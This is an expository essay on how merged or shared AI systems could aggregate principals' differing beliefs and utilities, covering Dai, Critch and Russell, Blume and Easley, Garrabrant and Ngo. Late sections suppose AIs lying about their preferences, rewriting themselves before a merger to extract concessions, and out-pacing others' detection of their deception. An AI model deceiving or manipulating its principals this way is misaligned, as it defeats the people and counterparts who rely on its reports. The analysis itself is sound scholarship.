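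A merged AI that adds up these utilities values the prize at 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 in either world, provided the prize goes to the AI whose guess was right. Buying both guesses is therefore worth an expected 5.4 utils and saving both dollars is worth only 4, so the merged AI buys both, and neither AI has a reason to refuse the merger. The method fails only for worlds to which one AI assigns a probability of 0, and the participant proposed giving the other AI everything in those worlds.

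The merged AI now maximises expected utility, but its utilities are state-dependent, like those Mongin examined in the 1990s. It values the same prize for the same AI nine times as much in one world as in the other. As others in the discussion objected, the redescription works for making decisions but not for forecasting, and it doesn't mean anyone really cares more about one result of a coin toss.

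If the AIs did care in this way, buying both guesses would be like trading apples for bananas. Each AI would give up something in a world it cared little about to get more in a world it cared about a lot, and neither would be mistaken. The case for ignoring the bet would then disappear, both for a society and for a merger.

But an agent could seemingly choose to care only about worlds where everything goes well, and a commenter on Dai's post asked why anyone would not do so. Dai replied that people do care about other worlds too, and that they don't change their priors for the same reason they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite value. The 2022 post *what does probability really mean* reports the impression that many people on the forum preferred the caring account, but expresses reservations about it.

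The account is easier to accept when AIs are choosing between whole theories of the universe, before any evidence, than when they disagree about the combination to a safe. If one AI's combination opened the safe, the other would ordinarily admit that it had been wrong. But if Ann and Ben disagree about whether a medicine is safe, an AI that treats this as a difference in what they care about would have no reason to tell either of them they were mistaken.

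### One negotiator for each person

In 2010, Dai proposed a way to build an AI for a group without first comparing its members' utilities. The designers create one AI for each person and give it that person's utility function. At a fixed time, the designers will choose one of these AIs at random and let it take over the universe. Until then, the AIs negotiate, and they get help enforcing their agreements if they need it.

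Suppose Ann and Ben each have an AI, and their town has to choose between a library, a pool and a hall. Without an agreement, one AI is chosen at random to decide, which gives an even chance of the library or the pool, so Ann and Ben each have an expected utility of 0.5. Both value the hall at 0.6, so their AIs can agree to build it whichever AI is chosen. Doubling Ann's utilities would not change this, because her AI would then compare 1.2 with 1. The random choice gives each AI a fallback if they don't agree, and after a complete agreement it no longer matters which AI is chosen.

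Dai thought the scheme was fair because everyone starts with equal bargaining power. Critics replied that people who already had more power would not accept this, and that people could gain by exaggerating what they wanted. Someone whose ideal amount of a good is 6 could program an AI to want 12, then have it settle for 6 in return for concessions elsewhere. Dai acknowledged that exaggeration was a standard concern in bargaining theory, but said AIs would need a solution to it anyway to negotiate with each other.

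The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had also worried that a negotiator might threaten to adopt a terrible policy to gain leverage. Dai suggested a floor on each AI's utilities, so that no outcome would count as worse than the original lottery. Threats of disaster would then have no effect, but the AIs would also stop trying to avoid disasters. With the floor at 0.5, Ann's AI would value a 10% chance of the library and a 90% chance of catastrophe at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It would prefer this to a safe compromise worth 0.54.

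Dai's proposal specifies the negotiators' utility functions but not their beliefs. If each AI also takes on its owner's beliefs, the AIs for the two duellists will agree to the duel, and the AIs for the people at the safe will agree to buy both guesses. Because each citizen has a representative that can refuse a deal, an AI designed this way for a society would honour the same bets as one formed by a voluntary merger. If the designers instead give every negotiator the same well-informed beliefs, these bets disappear, but the designers must decide what those beliefs should be.

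## Machines that serve principals with different beliefs, 2017 and 2018

Dai left open what kind of machine his negotiators would agree to build if each kept its owner's beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) answers this for principals who choose a machine's policy before it observes anything. The machine must evaluate each principal's gains using that principal's own beliefs. As evidence arrives, it must give more weight to the goals of whoever predicted it better. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a second account of the result in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

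Critch wanted to make shared machines more attractive than rival ones. Two nations that can't agree on how a joint AI should act may each build their own, and a race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch and Russell also had smaller cases in mind, such as an office assistant for a team or household robots for a family.

### Betting on a cake

In their main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or split it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They must choose the robot's policy, which tells it what to do after anything it might observe, before it sees the cake. Here are four of the policies they could choose:

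| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake whatever its colour | 20 | 20 |
| Give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Give a red cake to Alice and split a green one | 29 | 18 |
| Split a red cake and give a green one to Bob | 18 | 29 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the second policy to an equal split. This policy is in effect a bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake.

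A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this bet, whatever the weights. The colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake, so it doesn't affect the robot's scores. If the weights sum to 1 and Alice's is below 1/3, Bob gets every cake. If hers is between 1/3 and 2/3, they split it, and if it is above 2/3, she gets everything. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice would then never get more than half a cake, so her expected utility would be at most 20, less than the 27 each of them expects from the bet. Bob has the same problem when Alice's weight is exactly 2/3.

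### Where the shifting weights come from

In the general model, the machine acts over a fixed number of steps. Each principal has a utility function and beliefs about the world, including how the machine's actions will change it and what the machine will observe. The principals need to agree only on the available actions, the possible observations and the number of steps. They want a policy that is Pareto optimal when each judges it by their own beliefs.

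The machine can also choose between policies at random before it starts and then keep to the one it has chosen. If we plot every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility along one axis and Bob's along the other, a random choice between two policies lies on the straight line between them. The points therefore fill a convex shape, one with no dents or holes. For any point on its outer edge, where neither person can gain without the other losing, there is a pair of weights such that no policy has a higher value of

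w₁ × Alice's expected utility + w₂ × Bob's expected utility

This resembles Harsanyi's sum, but each person's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs. It is ex ante aggregation applied to a whole policy instead of a single choice.

To find out what the robot should do once it sees the cake, we can split this sum by colour. Suppose the weights are 0.5 each. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times what she gets from a red cake plus 0.1 times what she gets from a green one, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse. The part of the sum that depends on what happens to a red cake is therefore

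0.45 × Alice's utility + 0.05 × Bob's utility

Giving Alice the whole cake scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, the scores for Alice and Bob are swapped, so Bob gets it.

The same step works for any series of observations. After observing o, the machine chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(a, o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(a, o)

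P₁(o) is the probability that Alice assigned in advance to those observations, assuming the machine acted as it did. E₁(a, o) is the utility she would expect, after updating on those observations, if the machine did a and then continued with its policy. The rule is recursive because evaluating an action now requires working out what the machine would do later. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the weights keep their original proportions and the machine maximises Harsanyi's sum.

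The weights can move a long way even when the principals disagree only slightly. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and Alice gives each cake a 0.6 chance of being red while Bob gives it 0.4. They start with equal weights, and the first five cakes are all red:

| Red cakes so far | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | What the robot does with the latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Splits it |
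| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | Gives it to Alice |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Gives it to Alice |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Gives it to Alice |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Gives it to Alice |

Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. Bob would need four green cakes in a row before he got half a cake again.

### One Bayesian agent after all

Critch proves that these shifting weights are consistent with Bayesian rationality, because a single Bayesian agent would behave in the same way. Suppose the machine believes that someone tossed a coin before it was switched on, but it never sees the result. If the coin landed heads, which has probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the correct one to maximise. If it landed tails, which has probability w₂, the same is true of Bob's beliefs and utility function. The machine's expected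 utility for any policy is then w₁ times Alice's expectation plus w₂ times Bob's, which is exactly the sum that a Pareto optimal policy maximises. When the machine sees a red cake, conditionalisation raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and this change is the shift in weights.

This result favours the defenders of Bayesian rationality. Alice and Bob can have a machine that maximises expected utility, conditionalises and sticks to its plan, without accepting a policy that both think worse than another. The weights change as Raiffa's do in a linear pool, except that they apply to each person's goals as well as their beliefs. The cake example rules out only a Bayesian machine that averages the principals' beliefs and separately averages their utilities, as in the merger Dai first described. That machine would always split the cake.

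Critch's machine avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem because its utilities are state-dependent. For example, it assigns a cake for Alice a utility of 30 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails.

A drawback of this representation is that nobody believes in the coin, which Critch calls a fiction that links "is" and "ought". When Alice turns out to be right about the colour of a cake, the machine treats this as evidence that her wishes are the ones to satisfy, though neither she nor Bob thinks that being right about cakes affects whose wishes matter. Critch acknowledges that many people would say this confuses two different kinds of question. He also speculates that a person who roughly followed such a policy might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question when they were only shifting weight between outlooks, but he offers no evidence that people do this.

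Alice and Bob also can't use the robot's probabilities as forecasts. With equal weights, the robot gives a red cake a probability of 0.5. If we double all of Alice's utilities and set the weights to 1/3 for her and 2/3 for Bob, the robot will make exactly the same choices, but its probability of a red cake will be 0.37. The probability depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for the utilities, so someone who wanted the robot's forecast about the cake would need to get it another way.

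The weights also apply to everything the machine does later. At Dai's safe, a machine of this kind would buy both guesses, as each AI wants. If each AI had given its remaining 10% probability to the other's combination and they started with equal weights, the one whose guess opened the safe would have nine times the other's weight in every later decision. The AIs could not limit how much influence they staked, as ordinary gamblers can limit their bets.

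### The frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small machine that follows the rule. It moves north, south, east or west on a grid that represents a frozen lake. One principal, the optimist, wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. The other, the pessimist, wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that one move in five fails and sends the machine to the wrong neighbouring square. They computed a policy in advance with a standard planning method, then ran it on both slippery and non-slippery ice.

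On ice that was not slippery, the machine first headed for the pessimist's goal in the top right corner. Each successful move reduced the pessimist's weight relative to the optimist's, because the optimist had given it a probability of 1 and the pessimist had given it 0.8. After eight successes in a row, this relative weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting value. At the ninth frame, the machine turned and went to the optimist's goal.

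On slippery ice, the first move failed. The optimist had given failure a probability of 0, so her weight fell permanently to 0 and the machine went to the pessimist's goal.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect along the way, because someone who expects little from a shared machine may want to end the arrangement. At each point on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if the loser's beliefs were true. The pessimist remained hopeful until the ninth frame, when his expected reward began to fall sharply, while the optimist lost hope at the first slip.

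The experiment confirms that the rule can be programmed and behaves as the theorem predicts, but it was a very easy test because the machine always knew where it was on the grid and the simulated principals could not interfere. NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews alongside it. One referee asked for stronger experiments. Another pointed out that "reinforcement learning" was the wrong name, because the machine planned from models it already had instead of learning from rewards.

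### Traders who bet with their wealth

Economists had already found the same pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied how Pareto optimal allocations divide consumption over time among people with different beliefs. They found that whether someone keeps a share in the long run or ends up with almost nothing depends only on their beliefs and patience.

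*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) includes a case with two possible states in each period. Traders buy tickets that pay out in one state or the other. They have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each invests the same fraction of their wealth and divides it between the tickets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the states. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal wealth, and she gives state A a probability of 0.6 while he gives it 0.4. If we ignore consumption, a ticket that pays a dollar in state A costs 50 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If state A occurs, the money Alice invested grows by 20% and Bob's shrinks by 20%, so she now has 60% of their combined wealth. After five such periods she has 88%, the same as her weight after five red cakes. Although none of the traders in the example update their beliefs, Blume and Easley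 conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

If state A's true probability is 0.6, Bob's share eventually shrinks towards zero unless he is much more patient than Alice. If he values consumption in the next period at 99% of consumption now, she would have to value it at about 91% or less. The traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, as long as an extra dollar becomes ever more valuable to someone whose consumption approaches zero.

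A trader can also lose out by starting with more possibilities to consider than other traders have. Blume and Easley find that this happens among Bayesians who will all eventually learn the truth. Suppose Alice is certain from the start that each cake has a 0.6 chance of being red, while Bob begins by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 60 red cakes and 40 green ones, Bob also puts the chance at about 0.6. But if they started with equal weights, his has fallen to about 0.11, because his predictions were worse while he was learning what Alice already believed. Critch's machine would also reduce Bob's weight in this way, even though he and Alice now agree almost completely about cakes.

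*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's more general theorems, which concerns when a trader's share must shrink to nothing if traders learn and differ in patience. The simple case above doesn't depend on that theorem, because it follows from the law of large numbers. Blume and Easley also show that their conclusions can fail when people have no way to trade on some events. In one of their examples, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and ends up dominating the market.

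### Thirty instead of forty

The bet gives one person a utility of 30 and the other 0, so the total is always 30, regardless of the cake's colour. An equal split gives a total of 40. Anyone who adds the two utilities and uses a single probability for the colour will therefore prefer the split, whatever that probability is.

The objection doesn't depend on adding utilities. Suppose everyone came to accept Alice's probability of 0.9 for a red cake. The bet would then be worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. But a robot that ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it equally would be worth 27 to her and 6 to Bob. A similar improvement exists for any shared probability between 0 and 1. By the test in *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014), the bet is therefore inefficient under every average of Alice's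 and Bob's beliefs. It also fails the no-betting test, because Alice gains over an equal split only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) used a similar example in a presentation two years earlier. Joe is 90% sure that a pillow has natural filling, and Bob is 90% sure that the filling is artificial. They bet $100, cut the pillow open to find out, and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

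Critch's best reply is that Alice and Bob don't have to share a robot. If each expected a utility of 22 from owning a separate one, they would turn down a shared robot that split every cake but accept one that carried out the bet. When the alternative is an arms race, losing a quarter of the cake's total value may be worth accepting for the sake of cooperation, because a shared robot can't prevent the race if nobody agrees to build it.

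The strength of this reply depends on what the parties believe about the danger. In *New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, argued that rival developers already have strong reasons to cooperate, because superintelligent AIs that served different groups' values would differ far less from each other than from one that served nobody's. Parties who accepted this would hardly need a bet to persuade them. But MIRI noted that developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make such an AI safe, and those who expect it to be easy may want better terms before they agree to share.

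The reply doesn't cover citizens, because they have no veto. An AI that made citizens' future influence depend on the accuracy of their forecasts would need a different justification.

### Would the loser keep the bargain?

Once Bob has seen a red cake, he expects to get nothing from the robot and would rather renegotiate. Critch and Russell recognise this problem, saying that such bets could lead to more successful negotiations provided that the principals still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. A household might uphold a contract about a cake, but a nation that had lost nearly all its say over a powerful AI would have strong reason to sabotage the AI, and its rival would know this from the start.

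The loss may also fall on people who made no forecast. If a government has misjudged how the world works, its successors inherit the reduced weight, though they may have better judgement. The principals could avoid some of this by choosing a different point on the edge of the shape or, if they dread being left with nothing, by giving the machine utility functions that reflect that dread. With logarithmic utility, for example, the machine would always give Bob some cake as long as his weight was above 0. But this protects only principals who think about losing before they sign, and people who are 90% sure they are right may not think about it enough.

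One NeurIPS referee doubted that people would want a Pareto optimal policy here. The referee thought that in practice people often choose a fair outcome over a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them. Someone who cares about fairness for its own sake could include it in their utility function, and the theorem would still apply. Alice and Bob might then want a policy other than the bet.

### Does honesty pay?

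Another referee liked that the machine rewards accurate predictions, because this seemed to remove any reason to misreport one's beliefs. Critch was less confident and listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems, and the cake example supports this caution.

Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and relies on what Alice and Bob tell it. Bob truthfully reports a 0.1 chance of a red cake. Alice believes 0.9 but reports 0.5. If the cake is red, her weight is still five times Bob's, so she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.36 of the total, just enough for an even split. She therefore expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 she would expect if she told the truth. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get if the robot ignored the colour and always split the cake evenly.

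Bob can do the same. If both report 0.5, the robot finds no disagreement and splits the cake, so each gets 20. Each does better by reporting 0.5 than by telling the truth, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it eliminates the gain that made the shared robot attractive.

Critch also expects people to exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement to get a higher starting weight. Some principals could not report their beliefs accurately even if they wanted to, because few people have a precise probability for everything a machine might observe. Critch thinks the machine would probably have to learn both their beliefs and their utilities from their behaviour.

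### What the theorem leaves to the negotiators

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Critch notes that a machine could satisfy his definition of it by maximising one principal's utility and ignoring the other's. The principals still have to bargain over the weights, with their fallback options in mind.

Even the right weights may not select a single policy. With weights of 9/11 for Alice and 2/11 for Bob, two policies tie. Both give a red cake to Alice, but one gives a green cake to Bob and the other splits it. Under the first policy, Alice and Bob each expect 27. Under the second, Alice expects 29 and Bob 18. If Bob could get 22 on his own, only the first is acceptable to him, but the recursion ranks them equally. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs had the same problem with their coin toss. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that each pair of weights selects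 a single policy. The principals could also agree on the exact policy beforehand, including how to break ties.

Both papers assume that the principals know each other's beliefs, and that each has already taken the other's opinion into account and still disagrees. By Aumann's theorem, this can happen only if they started with different priors. In most disagreements, people also have different information. If Bob has secretly seen the baker's order for a green cake, Alice is accepting a bet she is certain to lose, and the robot will reward Bob for what he knows as if he had better judgement.

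Critch would like Alice to be able to trade some of her weight for Bob's information, but he has no general procedure for this. In the cake example, no trade would work. Bob is sure of a whole cake if he says nothing, so Alice would have to promise him the whole cake for the information, and she would gain nothing. The colour affects only the bet, so knowing it doesn't help the robot do anything better. If Bob knew instead that the oven was about to catch fire, sharing that could benefit both of them, and there might be a trade both would accept.

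## Giving up the independence axiom for groups, 2022 to 2026

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs would both accept a fair coin toss between their goals, but a weighted sum of their utilities can at best rank the toss equal to the two goals. A group that strictly prefers the toss violates the independence axiom, as Diamond's government did. Garrabrant (2022) defends such groups in *Geometric Rationality*. He uses the term for a family of techniques that maximise the geometric average of some quantity or, equivalently, its expected logarithm.

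### Multiplying instead of adding

To apply this to a group, we raise each member's expected utility to the power of that member's weight and multiply the results. With equal weights, this ranks options by the product of the members' expected utilities. The mathematician John Nash had used the same product to determine what two bargainers should agree on.

Suppose again that a merged AI would have a 0.6 chance of success with paperclips and a 0.5 chance with staples:

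| Plan | Paperclip AI's chance | Staple AI's chance | Sum with weights 5/11 and 6/11 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips for certain | 0.60 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Staples for certain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.075 |
| Coin that picks staples 6 times in 11 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.074 |

If the coin picks paperclips with probability q, the product is 0.6q × 0.5(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. A fair coin would still maximise the product if the chance of success with staples rose to 0.51, but the weighted sum would then be highest with staples alone.

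Multiplying expected utilities violates independence, but using logarithms does not in itself. Kelly betting, another technique in Garrabrant's family, maximises the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth, and a Kelly bettor is an ordinary Bayesian agent for whom each extra dollar matters less. The AIs' successor would also satisfy independence if it multiplied their utilities after learning who had succeeded, and then took the expected value. The coin toss would then score 0, because one of the two utilities is 0 whoever succeeds.

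Garrabrant argues for the product by imagining someone who chooses for a group without knowing which member she will be. A utilitarian in this position would maximise the members' average expected utility, while an egalitarian would maximise the lowest. Both need a common scale for everyone's utilities, which the members' preferences don't provide. Garrabrant shows that if the weights and zero points are settled and everyone can gain at once, there is a scale on which both would accept the option with the highest product.

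For the two AIs, we get this scale by dividing the paperclip AI's utilities by 0.3 and the staple AI's by 0.25. The fair coin then gives each AI an expected utility of 1, while pursuing either goal for certain gives one AI 2 and the other 0. The average is 1 in every case, so the utilitarian has no objection to the coin, which the egalitarian requires. But the scale was chosen to make them agree, and a utilitarian with independent evidence about which AI's wants were stronger would have no reason to adopt it.

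### Where to put zero

Multiplying utilities requires a zero point for each member, and Nash put it at what that member would get without an agreement. The group then multiplies the members' gains over these fallbacks. If the AIs' fallback is war, their chances in a war affect the coin:

| Paperclip AI's chance in a war | Staple AI's chance in a war | Probability that the coin picks paperclips | Paperclip AI's chance under the deal | Staple AI's chance under the deal |
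|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The group also has to exclude any option that leaves someone below their fallback. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a reconstruction of the theory on LessWrong, explains that two losses multiply to a positive number. Without this rule, with war chances of 0.20 each, a disaster that ruined both AIs would score (−0.20) × (−0.20) = 0.04, more than the best coin toss, which scores 0.08 × 0.067, or about 0.005.

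With three or more members, the fallback is harder to define, because some of them could cooperate without the others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara can share 12 units if they all agree, and each gets nothing alone. Maximizing the product of their gains gives them 4 each. But if Ann and Ben could share 10 without Cara, they would rather leave. Setting their fallbacks at 5 each and Cara's at 0 changes the division to about 5.67, 5.67 and 0.67. *Unpacking geometric rationality* avoids the problem by assuming that if anyone refuses, everyone acts alone, and it leaves the formation of factions an open question.

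AIs that are negotiating a merger can each estimate how they would do if the talks failed, and bargaining can start from those estimates. Citizens have no comparable fallback from which an AI for their society could start. Garrabrant suggests a default world in which everyone could have at least zero utility at the same time, but he doesn't say which world that is.

### A couple and a job offer

Garrabrant's main argument against independence concerns a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. Moving there would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. If the offer comes, they will go. If it doesn't,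 they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob has already benefited from the 80% chance of California.

He gives no utilities, but the following ones fit the story:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |

The last two plans mix Boston and Atlanta with the same 80% chance of California, so independence requires the couple to rank the plans in the same order as the cities. The couple ranks them in the opposite order, which Garrabrant sees as fairness between two people who share a decision. Someone who thinks only final outcomes matter will object that Bob gets nothing from the chance of California if he never goes there.

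One reader replied that the couple can keep independence if their utilities depend on whether the offer comes, so that they value Atlanta above Boston only when no offer comes. This is state-dependence again, and here it has a further problem. With the utilities above, the couple plans on Atlanta only if the chance of an offer is more than one in three. At a lower chance they plan on Boston, so their supposed utilities for the two cities would also have to change with the chance of an offer.

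Money offers a simpler solution. Suppose Bob can pay Alice for the move, and each unit he gives up is worth one unit to her. If the offer doesn't come, they could go to Boston and he could transfer 1.5 units to her. Alice would then have 3.5 and Bob 1.5, and both would do better than in Atlanta. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes a similar point about dividing tokens. Nash's solution gives some tokens to each person, but both can do better if one takes all the tokens and the other gets a fair share of the money. Garrabrant agrees that with unlimited transfers at a fixed rate, the couple should maximise a sum and then make the transfers. But he chose a decision too big for such compensation, so his argument applies to groups like the town with one library or pool to build, and much less to investors.

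### The penny for Boston

A standard objection to violating independence is that people who do so will change their plans midway and lose money. Suppose Alice and Bob choose the plan with Atlanta, and then learn that there is no job. A bookmaker offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they compare the cities afresh, Boston scores almost 6 and Atlanta 3, so they pay. They could have chosen the plan with Boston at the start and kept the penny.

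Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse the offer. They still count the chance they had of getting California, so they carry out the plan that was best before the news. Epstein and Segal gave the same solution for Diamond's government, and in both cases the group has to remember chances that have gone. *unpacking geometric rationality* accepts the answer but points out that, awkwardly, merely discovering a new option can reverse a group's preference between two old ones.

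Garrabrant goes further. He thinks Alice and Bob might still choose Atlanta even if the job offer came and was withdrawn before they had ever compared Atlanta with Boston, because they would have agreed to it if they had thought about it in time. The argument is weaker here because Bob made no promise that Alice can hold him to. The couple has to decide which earlier moment counts and what they believed then, and they may disagree about which moment to use.

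In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson extends this difficulty to a wider class of rules, which adjust each person's expected well-being to give more weight to the worse off and then add up the results. Using logarithms for the adjustment gives the same ranking as the product. Suppose an official must choose between two options after a fair coin toss. After heads, she can leave Ann and Ben with 10 each or give Ann 18 and Ben 5. After tails, the unequal option gives Ann 5 and Ben 18. The product is 100 for equality and 90 for the unequal option, so an official who multiplies after the toss always chooses equality. Yet before the toss, Ann and Ben would each expect 11.5 if she always chose the unequal option. A group that multiplies again at each step can thus carry out a plan that every member expects to be worse than another available plan. A group that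 adds utilities avoids this without committing to a plan in advance, because the unequal option has the higher total, 23 rather than 20, after either result.

Committing to the best plan in advance also solves the problem, but Gustafsson objects that the moment from which the group judges its plans seems arbitrary. If the group judges them from the first choice that each decision-maker ever faced, and different officials would act after heads and after tails, each official would choose equality, which is again the plan that everyone expects to be worse. If the group judges them from the beginning of time, many people had no definite prospects then, because they might never have existed. Gustafsson also objects that the committed official must knowingly give Ann 18 and leave Ben with 5 when she could have given them 10 each, which is an odd thing to do out of concern for the worse off.

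Neither objection is strong against a voluntary merger. The date of the contract is a natural point from which to judge plans, and the AIs sign it to improve their own prospects, with no special concern for the worse off. An AI that represents a society has no such date, and some citizens will be born after any date its designers choose.

### Agents as coalitions

A plan made in advance is useful only if the members stick to it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, builds his account of group agents on this problem. He had argued that as AIs became more intelligent, their goals would become more systematic and eventually very simple. In *Coalitional agency*, he explored one reason this might not happen, that AIs may try to protect the goals they already have. He came to think of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and that may themselves be coalitions.

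Ngo later illustrated the problem with weighted sums by supposing that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A successor that adds up their utilities gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or is indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest incentive could make it favor either of them. If Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide whose goals the successor will have, the loser has a strong incentive to break the deal. Since a successor usually has to ask people what they want, Alice and Bob may also both lie.

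Ngo concludes that agents who can't verify each other's honesty would agree on a decision procedure that each does best by following. One example is "I cut, you choose", in which Alice divides the cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers. Neither has to tell the other anything. For more complicated coalitions, Ngo suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to decide whose plan goes ahead, and votes to settle values. He calls the work vague and tentative, and he has no proof that bargaining agents would arrive at such a system.

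### Does every efficient merger maximise a sum?

A reader replied that two merging AIs would reject any merger if another were better for both, so they would reach the efficient frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses. Every point on that frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so a Bayesian successor with the right weights can reach it. Where the frontier is flat, the AIs may need to flip a coin to decide which Bayesian agent to build, but the reader expected realistic AIs to have curved frontiers.

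The reply is correct for a decision that the members can foresee, if the compromise lies on a curved frontier or at a corner. In Ann and Ben's town, the hall is worth 0.6 to each of them. It has both the highest product of utilities and the highest equally weighted sum, so the town can choose it without giving up independence.

The frontier for Dai's two AIs is a straight line from a 0.6 chance for one to a 0.5 chance for the other. They can still toss a coin before they build a Bayesian agent, but the only weights that make a fair coin optimal also make a coin that picks paperclips nine times in ten optimal. The weights therefore can't select the fair coin, but maximizing the product does.

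Unforeseen options cause a different problem. Suppose Ann and Ben have fixed equal weights, and a donor then offers a grand pool, worth 1.3 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Maximizing the sum now means choosing the grand pool over the hall, which leaves Ann with nothing. Maximizing the product would mean giving the grand pool only a 7% chance and otherwise building the hall, for an expected value of 0.56 to Ann and 0.65 to Ben.

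Ann might still have been right to accept the fixed weights. If the donor had been equally likely to offer a grand library worth 1.3 to her and nothing to Ben, she could have expected 0.65 from the weighted sum, but only about 0.60 from a group that applied the product afresh. So the reply also covers surprises, provided that the members think these could favour either of them and that the loser will keep the bargain. Ngo doubts both conditions. He argues that members can't bargain over situations they haven't imagined, and that bargaining over a method for making decisions is more practical. He also points out that a weighted sum rewards people for lying about how hard they are to please, and that outsiders could exploit it by selling the coalition cheap pies that only Alice may eat.

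The discussion returned to the 2017 idea that two AIs could build their successor in a place both can monitor. Ngo thinks this works only if an AI's utility function is written explicitly in its code. Two AIs that are uninterpretable neural networks could watch the whole process and still not know what goals the successor would have. An AI could also rewrite itself before the merger so that it really was furious without cake, and then demand more. One participant hoped that AIs could work out each other's original goals from their training records. Ngo answered that AIs' ability to deceive may grow as fast as their ability to detect deception.

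Ngo accepts that his coalitions, like democracies, will sometimes be inefficient, and he considers this necessary to keep anyone from holding all the power. His argument is more about trust than rationality. If members could verify each other's goals and enforce their contracts, they would have little reason to accept the inefficiency, and the reply would apply to most mergers.

### When can every member gain?

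Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize part of the coalitional idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a language model will produce. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They chose this measure because training pushes language models to assign a high log-probability to the text they see. If we take a weighted sum of the members' utilities and convert it back into probabilities, we get the geometric pool.

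A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. With only two outcomes, when two members differ, one can gain only if the other loses, because the pool's probability always lies between theirs. If Ann gives the library a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.7, the pool is good for Ben, who would like the library to be more likely, and bad for Ann.

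With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Here is an example in which Ann and Ben have equal weights:

| Distribution | Library | Pool | Hall | Ann's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's own | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | −0.554 |
| Ben's own | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −1.123 |
| Geometric pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.528 |
| Linear pool | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.79 | −0.839 |

Ben's figures mirror Ann's, so both gain from the geometric pool. It moves probability from the two outcomes they disagree about to the hall, which both favour.

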